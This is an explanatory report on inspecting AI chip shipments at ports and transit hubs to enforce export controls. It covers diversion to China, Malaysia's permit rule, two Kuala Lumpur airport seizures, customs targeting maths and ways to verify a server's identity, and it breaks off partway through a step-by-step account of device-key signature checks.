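# Physical inspection and transshipment checkpoints for AI chips

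## What a checkpoint inspection is asked to verify

Physical inspection of AI chips means opening a shipment at a port, airport, warehouse or test laboratory and checking its contents against the shipping documents. The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Companies use thousands of them to train and run large AI models. A checkpoint is any place where officials can lawfully stop chips in transit and examine them.

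Governments take an interest in AI chips because they are easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that computing power, or "compute", comes as hardware that officials can find, count and withhold. Whether an inspector can learn what a government wants to know by opening a crate depends on which claim about the crate is in doubt.

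### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. It prints many copies of a chip on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base, and an electronics firm attaches the finished package to a circuit board. Some boards are cards that fit an ordinary server. The more powerful versions usually sit eight together on one large board, and a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell adds ordinary processors, network connections, fans and a steel case to complete the machine. Nvidia's largest systems are whole racks, cabinets in which 72 accelerators work as one machine.

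The server maker sells to the data centre's operator, or to a distributor that sells to smaller resellers. A freight forwarder, which books transport and files the paperwork, then sends the crated servers by air. The crates may change planes or wait in a warehouse at a transit hub before a truck takes them to the data centre's loading dock.

For most of this journey, an accelerator sits in a box that someone can open. These boxes include cartons of cards leaving the board factory and crated servers at the server maker's dock, the distributor's and forwarder's warehouses, the airports and the data centre's door. Inspection is harder at either end of the journey. Wafers and bare packages are delicate and move between a handful of specialised firms. Once a server is installed, looking inside means taking a working machine out of service. Racks that ship ready-built are also hard to inspect,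 because one crate holds 72 accelerators behind cabling and cooling pipes.

The item an inspector counts also changes along the route. It may be a single chip or a server containing eight, so "six units" on a form could mean six accelerators or forty-eight. In 2024, Semafor relayed an account of a Chinese student who took $600 to carry six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs, while other sellers offered complete eight-chip servers for around $300,000.

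### Transshipment, diversion and the US rules

Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. It is an ordinary part of trade, and many ports and airports have a free zone for it, where traders can hold goods and re-export them without bringing them into the country's customs territory. Diversion is the illicit practice of sending controlled chips to a place, user or use other than the one the exporter declared or the licence allows. Inspectors often can't tell a diverted shipment from an ordinary transshipped one until they open it.

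In a typical case from October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers that had arrived from one Asian country, falsely declared as electric components, and were due to leave for another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Chinese sellers have told reporters about cruder disguises, including labels for tea or toys, and about overseas shell companies, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, the research group C4ADS (2026) traced three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

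The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules, licenses exports and investigates breaches. An exporter needs a licence to send the chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one, wherever the goods are going. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for buyers with a US parent company. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists the main items the rule covers under two codes on the control list, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that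 contain them.

Policy towards China itself keeps changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed H200 sales case by case since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress is preparing to bar sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. An inspector therefore has to know which rule applied on the day the goods left.

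US export controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between owners within a country. But American officials have no authority to open a crate in a Malaysian port, so they depend on the Malaysian government, which introduced its own permit for US-origin AI chips in 2025 under pressure from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has limited resources for the job. The Center for a New American Security calculated that smugglers' likely profits from just three reported cases were more than twice the bureau's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

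### How much gets through

The most detailed public estimate of AI compute smuggled into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute and a third of China's.

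An H100-equivalent measures computing power rather than the number of chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. On Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell-generation B200 counts as about two and a half, and an older A100 as about a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that it leaves out everything except operations. For example, the H200 has about three-quarters more memory than the H100 but still counts as exactly 1.

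Epoch AI combined two methods to produce its estimate. The first starts where chips leave legitimate trade, using indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected cases. The second starts in China's grey market and multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. Epoch AI ran both as Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation many times with each uncertain number drawn at random from its plausible range. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively, and the headline figure is a weighted average of the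 two simulations.

The least certain figure is the share of diversion that ever becomes known. Epoch AI put it between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and reports about a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and most of the allegations had not been proven in court when Epoch AI published. Epoch AI also averaged two estimates of the same quantity, which it acknowledges narrows the range, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

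CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because Epoch AI borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS. Trade statistics are more independent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, for example when the importing country records where goods were made and the exporting country records only their next stop.

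Epoch AI's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, which a checkpoint could in principle catch. Its median is 466,000 physical chips. If they had all travelled in eight-chip servers, that would be about 58,000 servers, or about 80 a day over two years. A single $12.2 million seizure is small compared with that flow.

### Six claims about a crate

"Check the shipment" can mean at least six different things.

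The first thing an inspection is asked to verify is the number of units. A count is useful only when compared with another count. For example, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, a gap that neither figure would reveal alone.

Second, inspectors check that the units are genuine, working accelerators of the declared make, not counterfeits, empty cases or cheaper chips under a false label. Third, they check which particular units these are. Otherwise, an owner can show the same server to two inspectors, or swap a licensed machine for another of the same model.

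The fourth claim concerns what the units can do. US rules set many of their thresholds by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, belongs to the same chip generation as the H200 but has about a sixth of its processing power. An officer is unlikely to spot that difference by eye.

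The fifth claim is that nobody has altered the units, either physically, for example by adding a component, or in their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The sixth claim is about where the units will go and what their owner will use them for.

| Claim | Observable in transit, power off | Needs the machine switched on | Concerns the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many units | Yes, with the covers off | No | No |
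| They are genuine | Partly, from parts and markings | Yes, to show that they work as the real product does | No |
| Which units they are | Printed serial numbers only | Yes, for an identity stored inside the chip | No |
| What they can do | Only by trusting the model name | Yes, by measuring performance | No |
| Nobody has altered them | Visible changes only | Yes, for firmware | Partly: someone may alter them later |
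| Where they will go and for what use | Only the declared buyer and address | Switching on does not help | Yes |

Customs officers can do the checks in the first column with ordinary tools and some training. Those in the second column require power, cooling, test software and someone who knows the machine, which few cargo sheds have. No equipment helps with the last row. An inspector can read the buyer's name and ask whether the order makes sense, but can't observe a use that is weeks or years away. On licensed sales to China, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits.

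Confirming a chip's location does not show who is using it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cites critics of a US bill on chip tracking who point out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Under the November rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers changes of use after export. An operator whose chips passed every check at the airport can therefore break the rule a year later, without moving them, by signing up a new customer.

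### Two settings

Which of these claims matters most depends on who wants them verified. In one setting, a state enforces its own export controls against smugglers, who have money and plausible paperwork but rarely a laboratory. Within its territory, the state can seize goods, prosecute people and select shipments for inspection without warning. Smugglers want the inspector to see less than is there, which is why the servers were declared as electric components.

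In the other, states check each other under an agreement, for instance one that caps how many accelerators each may hold. So far, this has only been proposed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such a system could track, among other things, the total number of chips in use, their computing capability and their location. It also warns that supply chains would need better security to stop anyone from smuggling or manipulating chips before they reach a protected site. A government is far better equipped than a smuggler to tamper with firmware or hardware. It may also use a dummy server, a non-working replica, to replace a real one that has been moved to an undeclared location. The Board expects that several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together to rule out hidden backdoors, because each side guards secrets and distrusts the other's instruments.

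The same crate therefore requires different checks depending on the purpose of the inspection. A customs officer who finds H200s labeled as electric components already has grounds to hold the shipment. An inspector working under an agreement may find exactly the declared number of servers and still have most of the work left, because the other side has yet to show that the servers are real, unaltered and the same machines that inspectors will count again next year.

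## Choosing where to stop chips and which shipments to open

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers moved 58,000 such servers into China over two years, which together would weigh about 7,500 tonnes. Hong Kong's airport alone handled about 4.9 million tonnes of cargo in 2024. Officers who opened boxes at random would rarely find a smuggled chip, so they have to decide where along the route to stop goods and which consignments to open. A consignment is whatever one sender ships to one recipient under one transport document, from a single card to several pallets of servers.

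### Four places to stop a crate

| Place | Power to open the goods | Consignments to choose from | Delay and cost | What a smuggler can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server assembler | Local law, or the maker's consent | Few sites, and most crates are relevant | Low, as the machine is already open for testing | Divert the goods at any later stop |
| Exporting country's border | Strong, because customs can hold goods that lack a licence | Many, each with an export declaration | Hours or days, and perhaps a missed flight | Change the recipient once the goods are abroad |
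| Transit hub | Depends on local law for transit goods and free zones | Very many, most of them unrelated to chips | High, because connections are short | Use another hub for the last leg |
| Destination's border | Strong, if the government wants to use it | Many, each with an import declaration | Hours or days | Resell the goods or re-export them |

An inspection at the assembler is cheap, but it happens before any chips have been diverted. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's processors into servers, says that a server found in Shanghai with banned chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If so, an inspector at the factory would have found a genuine machine with papers for Malaysia. Stopping shipments at the origin is more useful when officials already distrust the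 buyer. Epoch AI notes that in the Super Micro case, the Bureau of Industry and Security put a hold on shipments to the customer that prosecutors call "Company-1" long before the indictment became public.

Officers have the clearest legal power at the exporting country's border, but for many servers that country isn't the United States. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from El Monte, California. The goods went through freight firms in Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). American customs could have opened those crates, but it can't inspect servers that a Taiwanese firm ships straight to Southeast Asia. H200s licensed for China are an exception, because they pass through the United States for testing.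 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. At $300,000 each, that would be about 6,200 eight-chip servers, though the total also includes cheaper computers.

At a transit hub, an officer has a better chance of seeing evidence of diversion, because by then the smuggler usually needs a false description, a new recipient or both. But the officer also has far more unrelated cargo to sort through and less time to do it. A hub that often made freight miss its connections would lose business. Malaysia also has to consider its manufacturing industry, because it is a major centre for assembling AI servers. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) reported fears that new controls there might hurt Super Micro and the Taiwanese assembler Wiwynn.

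Checks at the last border are of little use when the chips are going to China, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there and Chinese customs has no reason to stop them. They are more useful when the declared destination carries them out. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). When questions arose in November 2026 about chips that the cloud company Megaspeed had brought in, the trade ministry had to ask customs to find out whether any had left the country. A record made on arrival would have given officials a list to check against.

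To enforce export controls, it is best to record servers at the assembler and open them at the transshipment hub. An officer in Kuala Lumpur with access to the assembler's records could use a server's serial number to find out which buyer was supposed to have it.

### Malaysia's permit rule

A hub can only do this work if its law covers goods that never formally enter the country, as Malaysia's now does. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. The US wanted to ensure that servers reached their declared destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship", Fortune (2025) reported. On 14 July the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips (*Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance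 AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025).

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. A trader whose product meets the technical thresholds, or who can't tell whether it does, must email an assessment form to the ministry at least 30 days before the goods move. The trader gives the chip's model, maker and country of origin, the quantity, the end user and intended use, the airports of loading and discharge, and, if there is one, the number of the air waybill, which is the airline's receipt and contract for the consignment. Officials then decide whether the trader needs a permit. The permit application must include a re-export licence from the originating country and the manufacturer's export-control classification.

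Under MITI's guideline, the rule applies in free industrial and commercial zones. A crate of AI servers in the airport's free zone should therefore have a matching form or permit, which a customs officer can easily check. The rule burdens honest traders, because 30 days is a long time for goods that might otherwise change planes within hours. MITI lets companies with an approved compliance programme apply for permits covering several shipments.

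The thresholds in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) follow the American ones. A chip is covered if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. Less powerful data-centre chips are also covered if their performance density, meaning processing performance per square millimetre of silicon, is high enough. An H100, at about 15,800, has more than three times the processing performance of the main threshold. The H20 is below every threshold. Its processing performance is about 2,370, against a threshold of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and its density is about 2.9, against 3.2 for chips with less processing performance. An officer who mistakes an H200 for an H20 would therefore conclude that the shipment needs no permit.

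How far the law goes is also not entirely clear. MITI based the rule on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" power over goods that aren't on the official control list. Under the directive, a trader must give the 30-day notice when it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will serve a "restricted activity", meaning work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people engaged in it. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners wrote in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, a trader with no such suspicion doesn't have to give notice. The law firm Baker McKenzie questioned how closely MITI would police chips bound for Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. It also pointed out that the directive isn't limited to American chips, although the ministry's press statement was.

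The guideline, which MITI updated in December 2025, supports a broader reading because its steps tie the form to the chip's specifications and don't mention the trader's suspicions. Customs appears to take the broader view too. Officers may not need to settle this question when a shipper has lied about the contents, because the directive separately makes anyone who makes a false declaration subject to enforcement under the Act and other Malaysian laws.

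A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million, about $4.9 million at October 2026 exchange rates. That is less than half the value of either shipment customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2026, so a smuggling company may lose more from a seizure than from the fine.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

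On 5 June 2026 officers inspecting the airport's free zone found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Customs valued them at RM52.9 million. The Straits Times reported that the shipper had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country. The servers lacked the permit required for re-export, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026).

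Four months later, at about 11.30 on the morning of 15 October, officers inspected a warehouse in the same zone and found 30 more. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) relays these details from Malaysian media and adds that the goods arrived under a single air waybill. This time they were labelled "electronic components" and valued at about RM49.5 million. Customs suspected the network behind the June shipment and linked it to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total, according to *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The June and October shipments together total RM102.4 million, so the other three were probably small.

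In both cases, officials said that a Malaysian company had handled the shipment and that investigators had called the company in. They had made no arrests by the October briefing. Officials withheld the countries of origin and destination, the maker and model of the chips, and the final recipient. The reports describe each search as an "inspection" without explaining why officers chose that cargo. Officers may have acted on a tip, a pattern in the cargo data or, in October, a lead from the June investigation, or they may have found the servers on a routine visit. The seizures show that customs can find AI servers in a free zone, but not which method of choosing cargo works.

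The June servers were valued at about RM735,000 ($180,000) each and the October ones at RM1.65 million ($400,000), which suggests they were different models, perhaps with older chips or part-filled machines in June. If every server held eight accelerators, customs caught 816 in total. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 280,000, so catching 816 a year would stop about 0.3 per cent of such a flow.

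### From cargo data to an open crate

Officers usually choose which shipments to open by checking several kinds of information, starting with the easiest to obtain. The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body that sets customs standards, based its 2005 SAFE Framework on this approach. Under it, carriers send cargo details electronically in advance, customs scores each consignment for risk, and officers scan the riskiest before they open anything.

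Little data arrives before an aircraft is loaded. The standard set for air cargo is the sender's and recipient's names and addresses, the number of pieces, the weight, a short description and the air waybill number. Even this can be enough to flag chips when shippers describe them honestly. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips named explicitly in documents or trade data, so a keyword search might have caught many of these shipments at the time. The same search would have missed both Kuala Lumpur shipments.

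A tariff code usually comes later, with the full customs declaration, and goods that only pass through a hub may not need one. A complete server normally falls under code 8471.50, for processing units, and an accelerator board under 8473.30, for computer parts. Both codes also cover cheap equipment, and neither depends on computing power. An officer learns more from a mismatch, such as when a shipper uses the code for parts but the pieces are the size and weight of complete machines.

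Weight is harder to falsify than value, because airlines weigh cargo to balance the aircraft and to charge for it, while shippers declare the value themselves. If the October servers weighed 130 kilograms each, they were worth about $3,000 a kilogram. If the shipper had declared them as components worth $50 a kilogram, an officer would have seen 30 identical pieces, each as heavy as a large server but priced like scrap electronics. Declaring a realistic value would have removed that mismatch, but the shipper would then have had to explain why a crate of components was worth $400,000.

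Officials can also check the companies for warning signs. MITI's list includes large transactions with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, unclear onward destinations from a free zone, and more chips than a data centre has a clear use for. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use most of the servers it bought. An official could have discovered this by comparing the orders with the company's floor space and power supply. Small purchases are much harder to spot. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips inside larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials.

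Tips can point an officer to a particular crate, but they depend on people in several countries passing them on. In November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies. Teoh reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Past seizures can also provide leads. Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier deals. Records of those deals also contain names and addresses that customs can search for in new shipments.

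An X-ray image is the last check before opening the crate. It shows shape and density, so a complete server, with its fans and large metal heat sinks, looks different from tea, toys or loose parts. A scanner could have exposed the disguises that Chinese sellers have described to reporters. But X-rays can't reliably distinguish an H200 from an H20, which look much the same under a heat sink, and stacked metal cases can obscure one another. Since 2021, international aviation rules have required explosives screening for nearly all international air cargo that doesn't come from an approved shipper, so many crates already pass through a scanner, though the operators are looking for explosives rather than chips. Customs officers also search computer equipment for drugs. Five days after the June seizure, Malaysian customs found 4,760 vape cartridges containing methamphetamine inside the casings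 of central processing units.

### How well targeting works

No customs service appears to have published how often its targeting finds diverted AI chips. The best-documented comparison is the US Container Security Initiative, which began in 2002. American officers at foreign ports review data on containers bound for the United States and ask local officials to examine the riskiest. *Container Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that officers had not screened the data for about 35 per cent of the shipments leaving these ports, partly because of staff shortages. It also found that local officials had not inspected about 28 per cent of the containers that the Americans referred to them.

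The United States would meet the same difficulty with chips in Malaysia or Singapore, since it can suggest which crate to inspect but needs a local officer to open it. Inspecting every shipment has not worked either. In 2007 Congress ordered the scanning of every US-bound sea container by 2012, and successive administrations have postponed the requirement ever since.

American customs has usually rated only a tiny share of sea cargo as high risk, which GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) put at less than 1 per cent of about 11.6 million container shipments a year. A low share keeps the work manageable, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous containers officers rated as safe. Customs could find out only by opening a random sample of the containers it had cleared and comparing the results. GAO urged the agency in 2012 to assess its targeting system regularly. This evidence suggests that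 targeting lets a small staff handle a large flow, but its accuracy is mostly unknown.

Accurate targeting lets officers find more diverted consignments with the same number of inspections. Suppose 10,000 consignments pass through a hub, 50 of them diverted, and officers have time to open 200. If they choose at random, they will find 200 × 50/10,000 = 1 diverted consignment on average, with about a 36 per cent chance of finding none. If a targeting rule places 20 of the 50 among the 200 they open, they will find 20.

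| | Random choice | Targeting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted consignments found | 1 on average | 20 |
| Legitimate consignments opened | 199 on average | 180 |
| Diverted consignments missed | 49 on average | 30 |
| Chance of catching any one diverted consignment | 2% | 40% |

Officers would have to open 4,000 crates at random to expect the same 20 finds. Even with the good rule, nine out of ten crates they open would be legitimate, so the delay per inspection matters to a hub.

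The difference in catch rates also affects whether smuggling is profitable. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for one unit of money, sells it for *R* and loses it to customs with probability *p*. The expected profit is (1 − *p*)*R* − 1, which falls to zero when *p* = 1 − 1/*R*. That is 33 per cent for a resale price of 1.5 and 50 per cent for a price of 2. A random check that catches 2 per cent of shipments would reduce the expected profit only slightly, while a rule that catches 40 per cent could wipe it out at the lower price. Transport costs, fines and the risk of prison would lower the break-even point.

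The 20 finds are an assumption, however, and a rule that performs this well today may do worse next year, as smugglers learn what draws attention and change their labels. A customs service can guard against this by opening some crates at random. If officers used 180 openings for targeting and 20 for random checks, they would give up about two finds. The random checks would find a diverted consignment only about once in 15 rounds, because so few of the remaining crates are diverted. Officers would learn very little from them in the short run about what the rule misses, but every label and route would carry some risk of inspection.

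Customs can also improve its odds of finding diverted chips by removing trustworthy shipments from the main inspection pool. US senator Tom Cotton (2025) made a similar proposal in a letter to the commerce secretary, suggesting priority customs clearance in Malaysia for advanced chips with built-in anti-diversion features. If half of the 10,000 consignments qualified and none of those were diverted, 200 random openings among the rest would find two diverted consignments on average instead of one. The benefit disappears if smugglers can get their goods into the priority lane, so officers would still need to open some priority shipments.

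### Comparing two countries' trade records

Trade statistics can help customs decide which routes deserve attention. When goods move from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. An analyst can subtract Malaysia's recorded server exports to China from China's recorded server imports from Malaysia, then look for the cause of any difference. Juniewicz made this comparison for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion in imports and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports, which leaves $3.2 billion unexplained.

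The trade is legal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide smuggled servers from Chinese customs, and they can appear in official Chinese statistics. But the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to declare the same goods as something else. Smuggling would therefore produce a gap in the direction that Juniewicz found.

Other explanations could produce the same gap. Malaysian factories may sell servers to traders in Singapore who resell them to China, so Malaysia and China would record different trading partners for the same goods. Malaysia's large server industry makes this a serious possibility. The two countries may also use different tariff codes, with one recording complete servers and the other computer parts. Goods that only pass through a free zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value,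 but this adds little for goods worth thousands of dollars a kilogram. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January also explain little of a gap measured over two years.

An analyst could test some of these explanations. If servers were going to China through Singapore, Malaysia's exports to Singapore should be larger than Singapore's recorded imports for its own use. If the gap came from a difference in codes, Malaysia's exports of computer parts to China should exceed the imports China records. China's import value per kilogram would help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The gap is good evidence that the route deserves attention, but the amount smuggled could be well below $3.2 billion.

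Malaysia's permit rule could provide another test, since there is no obvious reason for recording habits to have changed when it took effect in July 2025. The two-year totals combine about 18 months before the rule with fewer than six after it, so they can't show its effect. Monthly figures would be more useful but still ambiguous, because a fall in Chinese imports from Malaysia could mean that smugglers had stopped or had switched to routing chips through another country.

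### Do smugglers just change routes?

Smugglers have alternative routes. C4ADS traced shipments through three countries, and The Straits Times has carried a report that Taiwan suspects smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China via Japan. Some sellers advertise their routes openly. On 12 October 2026, three days before the second Kuala Lumpur seizure, a Chinese company called Runli Tech offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips on the messaging service Telegram. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong, and from there to Russia or elsewhere, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The advertisement suggests that three months of inspections and publicity after the June seizure had not put sellers off the route, though it doesn't prove that the servers existed or moved.

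The Kuala Lumpur cases also suggest that smugglers may reuse routes. If customs is right that one network was behind both shipments, it lost 72 servers in June and then sent 30 more through the same free zone, under almost the same description. Perhaps changing routes is expensive because it requires new front companies and a new freight forwarder, or perhaps enough shipments were getting through for the network to accept the losses. Only the first explanation would encourage inspectors, and customs has not published enough to show which is right.

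In the earlier example, if smugglers reroute half of their traffic from a hub that catches 40 per cent of diverted consignments to one that catches 2 per cent, the overall catch rate falls to 21 per cent. That is still about ten times the rate from random inspection, but it is below the 33 per cent needed to make smuggling unprofitable, so one well-run hub may reduce the flow without eliminating the profit.

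Controls that cover several countries leave smugglers fewer alternative routes. In November 2026, the United States extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. WireScreen reported that Runli Tech then warned customers in an advertisement that chips held in Malaysia or Hong Kong might no longer be legal to re-export. The warning shows that at least one seller expected the broader rule to affect business, but it is weak evidence that smuggling fell, and a seller may use such a warning to justify higher prices.

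Customs services could also track the companies involved, since a network that changes airports may keep the same forwarder, bank or buyer. The October investigation should have produced such leads, including the name of the Malaysian firm that handled the shipment and the country the servers came from. Officials have published neither, so customs services elsewhere can use them only if Malaysia shares them privately.

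## Confirming that the machines are real and which ones they are

A large metal case with fans and the right logo may hold a working AI server, an older machine or nothing useful. Even if the server works, an inspector still has to identify the individual unit, because factories make thousands of the same model. A serial number can help show both that the machine is real and which one it is, but only if nobody could have copied the number onto something else.

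### Six identifiers, from the carton to the chip

The table lists six identifiers from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for two people handling an air-cooled, eight-chip server and include putting it back in its box.

| Identifier | What the inspector needs | Time per boxed server | What a forger needs to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton label | A barcode scanner and the shipping list | 15 seconds | A label printer, or the real label |
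| Label on the server's case | An open carton | 10 minutes | A similar case and a label |
| Serial numbers on the boards | An open lid and the maker's build records | 30 minutes | Convincing boards with copied numbers |
| Serial numbers reported by the running machine | Power, cooling and a laptop | 60 minutes | A working computer with altered software or firmware |
| Identifier fused into each chip | The same, plus software that reads it | Under a minute more | Altered software that repeats a real chip's number |
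| Reply signed with the device key | The same, plus the maker's certificate | About 5 minutes more | The real chip, its stolen key, or a link to the real chip elsewhere |

A carton label is good for catching honest mistakes, such as a pallet sent to the wrong customer, but it is weak evidence about the contents because it is only attached to the box. A smuggler may not need to print a fake label, because warm air softens the glue and the genuine one can then be peeled off in one piece and stuck on another box.

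Reading the label on the case takes longer, mostly because someone has to cut the straps and lift out the packing, but it is still a printed number. A U.S. Department of Justice case about retail fraud shows that a matching serial number doesn't prove a product is genuine. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants bought genuine iPads and AirPods, then returned counterfeits with the same serial numbers in the genuine packaging, often resealed with imitation stickers. A shop assistant could not have detected such a counterfeit by comparing its serial number with the receipt.

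With the lid off, an inspector can read the numbers on the circuit boards and check them against the maker's record, which normally shows which boards went into which case. This check catches a forger who copied only the outside label, but not one who opened the real server and copied everything. Some markings are under heat sinks, and removing the heat sinks in a warehouse could damage the machine.

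The next three identifiers require a running server. An eight-chip H100 machine can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, but an inspector can leave the accelerators idle while identifying it. Starting the machine takes several minutes. The inspector then connects a laptop to the management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware, and requests a list of parts. Alternatively, the inspector can start the server from a trusted drive and run Nvidia's utility, which lists the model and serial number of each accelerator. Liquid-cooled machines are harder to run because they also need a coolant supply.

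A replica that doesn't work fails at this point. But a server's list of parts depends on software and on memory that its owner may be able to rewrite. For years, sellers of fake graphics cards have reprogrammed old cards so that a computer displays the name of a newer model.

A fused identifier is harder to change. During production, the chipmaker permanently alters tiny fuses in the silicon to record a number, which stays the same even if somebody replaces the label, the case or the firmware. However, anyone who has run software on the real chip can read the number and program a fake to repeat it.

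### A signed reply, step by step

Inspectors can avoid this problem by testing for a device key, a secret number inside the chip that a forger can't read. The chip can use the key to sign messages without revealing it. Each secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not, in practice, to work out the secret. Nvidia has put device keys in its data-centre accelerators since the H100, mainly so that customers who rent machines can check them remotely. On the H100, this function is part of a security mode called confidential computing, which an inspector may have to switch on first.

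The check works as follows:

1. Before the visit, the inspector obtains the maker's root certificate, which contains the public key that the maker uses to vouch for its chips. It has to come from the maker, because a forger could supply a false one with the server.
2. The inspector's laptop generates a fresh random number, *r*, and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip joins *r* to a message, *m*, which contains details such as measurements of its firmware, and signs both with its secret key, *d*. The result is a signature, *s* = Sign(*d*, *r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "joined to".
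4. The chip returns *m*, *s* and a certificate that links its public key, *Q*, to its identity.
5. The laptop checks that the maker signed the certificate, directly or through a chain of other certificates, and that the maker hasn't since cancelled it.
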